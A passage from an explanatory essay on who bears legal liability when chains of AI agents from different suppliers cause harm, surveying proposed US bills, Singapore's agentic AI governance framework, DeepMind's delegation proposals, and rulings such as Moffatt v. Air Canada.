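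One proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. It would also introduce civil penalties and let the government stop a dangerous model in an emergency. Three members of the House published it in outline on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, so California could keep its own stronger rules. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text.

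Their announcement does not mention compensation for people harmed. The safety rules it describes are for the companies that develop the most advanced models, and the two suppliers may have built their subagents on another company's model.

Several other bills also concentrate on developers:

- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
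- A Senate bill would make both the developers and the operators of agents liable for hacking incidents, in criminal as well as civil law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported.
- A 2025 bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee would treat an AI system as a product. It defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates one for their own purposes or for a third party's use, which would include the clinic.

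### What to settle at a handoff

Guidance for companies focuses more on the point at which one party passes work to another. Singapore's government launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

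The May 2026 revision of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes the example of an agent making an appointment for the wrong date, an error that could affect a patient's health. It also warns that testing agents individually cannot predict everything they will do together.

IMDA starts from the position that the company deploying an agent remains accountable for it. That company should set out its suppliers' obligations in its contracts, including security and performance guarantees. It should also ask suppliers for disclosures and for features such as logs of tool calls. If a supplier refuses, the company should consider another product or give the agent less to do. The clinic might, for instance, let the reminder subagent draft messages but not send them.

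The framework recommends human approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending messages to outsiders. Because people tire of approving requests, it also suggests tracking how quickly they respond and how often they reject one. If the clinic's receptionist spent two seconds on each reminder and rejected none, the records would show managers that the check was not working. The records would be evidence against the clinic's procedure more than against the receptionist.

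Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose stricter terms for agents that delegate to other agents. An orchestrator should delegate work only if someone can verify the result, and should keep dividing the work until someone can. When a subagent finishes, the orchestrator issues a signed certificate that the work met its specification. An agent that passes work further down must check the result and send the certificates back up the chain. The agent at the top then checks the work of the agent below it, including how well that agent checked others.

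In the clinic's case, all those certificates would be accurate, because the specifications did not state whether the day or the month came first in a date. The Coast Guard's contract had the same kind of gap, because it did not specify what the security cameras should cover. Two other parts of the proposal would help more. One would hold each agent accountable for the whole task it accepted, including anything it passed on to others, so the orchestrator could not blame its suppliers. The other would train agents to question instructions that are permissible but ambiguous, such as a date written 04/03.

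Tomašev and colleagues also suggest "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens below it, or stop and ask a person for new authority. They want stricter firebreaks for actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an email. The platform company might therefore have to insure the clinic against a wrong reminder, or have the orchestrator ask before sending. The second option could recreate the problem of the receptionist and her batch of 300. They acknowledge this risk and advise asking only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

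*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of proving whose agent it was. It proposes giving each agent a digital credential that names its human owner and the limits of its authority. In its example, a woman named Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 for a fixed period. The table compares these proposals with Solozobov's, which specifies the evidence a court or regulator would need.

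| Proposal | Record | Verify | Hold responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | The agent's identity, whom it acts for and the authority it received | Suppliers' disclosures and security features; the agents' performance before and after launch | The deploying company, with suppliers' obligations set by contract |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Who delegated what to whom | Each result, and each agent's checks on those below it | Each agent for its whole task, with claims passing down the chain |
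| Solozobov | The task, its constraints, the limits of authority and who produced each part | The agent's stated reasons, against independent evidence | Left to the law |
| *Who is the 'I' in AI?* | The agent's owner and its temporary permissions | The credential | The human owner |

Most of this remains untested. Solozobov describes his additions as analytical constructs and warns that the user of a commercial subagent cannot force the supplier to reveal how it works. Tomašev and colleagues assume markets in which agents bid for tasks and post bonds, and software releases the payments. Better records would help whichever rule applied. *Liability rules and standards*, from the US government agency NTIA, notes that disclosure can help injured people decide whether to sue and help companies defend themselves.

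### Full responsibility or a share

One way to deal with the problem of many hands is strict liability, which would make the clinic pay for any injury its system caused, even if the clinic had been careful. The patient chose the clinic and has probably never heard of the other three companies. She would have to prove only that the clinic's system sent the wrong date and that the delay led to her injury. Solozobov notes that strict liability needs less evidence than rules based on fault, because nobody has to establish what each agent had authority to do. The clinic also decided to use the system and benefits from it. Having to pay for injuries would give it good reason to insure itself and to test the system with an ambiguous date.

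The clinic could object that having to pay does not give it the power to fix the problem. It can't inspect its suppliers' software, and a small clinic is unlikely to persuade a large company to change its standard contract. If that contract limits compensation to one year's fees, or $6,000, the platform company would pay at most 2 percent of a $300,000 claim, although it could correct the fault for all of its customers at once. Much like its receptionist, the clinic would take the blame for something it could barely control.

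Alternatively, each company could pay a share that reflects its control over the outcome. This is closer to Thompson's preference for judging each contributor separately. It would also give the platform company a reason to act, since it may see the same two subagents disagree at hundreds of clinics.

But the shares would depend on evidence that is often poor. Even the best attribution methods identified the wrong step in about half of the runs on one benchmark, and researchers disagree about what makes a step responsible for a failure. A rule based on control may also encourage companies to give up control. If checking date formats increased the platform company's share, its lawyers might advise it not to check. Overlapping control also causes problems, as it did between the Army and Boeing, and Boeing's best-efforts contract protected its fee anyway.

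Supporters of dividing liability into shares can answer that juries already divide fault on imperfect evidence. A court could also consider the control a company should have exercised, so that neglecting oversight would not reduce its share. This is a good answer to the platform company's lawyers, but it does less for the patient, who has to wait while four businesses argue about percentages.

The two rules can be combined. The clinic could owe the patient the full amount and then recover most of it from the companies with more control. The EU directive already works roughly this way among manufacturers. Extending this to every company that deploys agents would spare patients the dispute over attribution. It would be fair to the clinic only if the clinic could afford to pay first and the law stopped its suppliers from using their contracts to limit their share to almost nothing.

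### What the courts have not decided

Two rulings from 2024 address simpler cases, in which AI agents from different companies were not passing work to one another. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. In the other case, a federal judge in California let a discrimination claim go ahead against Workday, whose software screened job applicants, on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers using the software. So a company that deploys AI can be liable for what the AI tells customers, and the AI's supplier may be liable too.

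No court appears to have divided liability between the maker of an orchestrator, the makers of its subagents and the company using them. A California judge will have to decide how far the foreseeability defence extends. A clinic might argue that nobody could have predicted what the agents would do together, but that is close to the banned argument that the AI acted by itself. No European court has yet applied the revised directive, so it is unclear whether a business becomes a manufacturer by connecting agents it has bought. Early lawsuits may not resolve these questions, because companies can settle before a judgment, as Bollinger did over the patrol boats.
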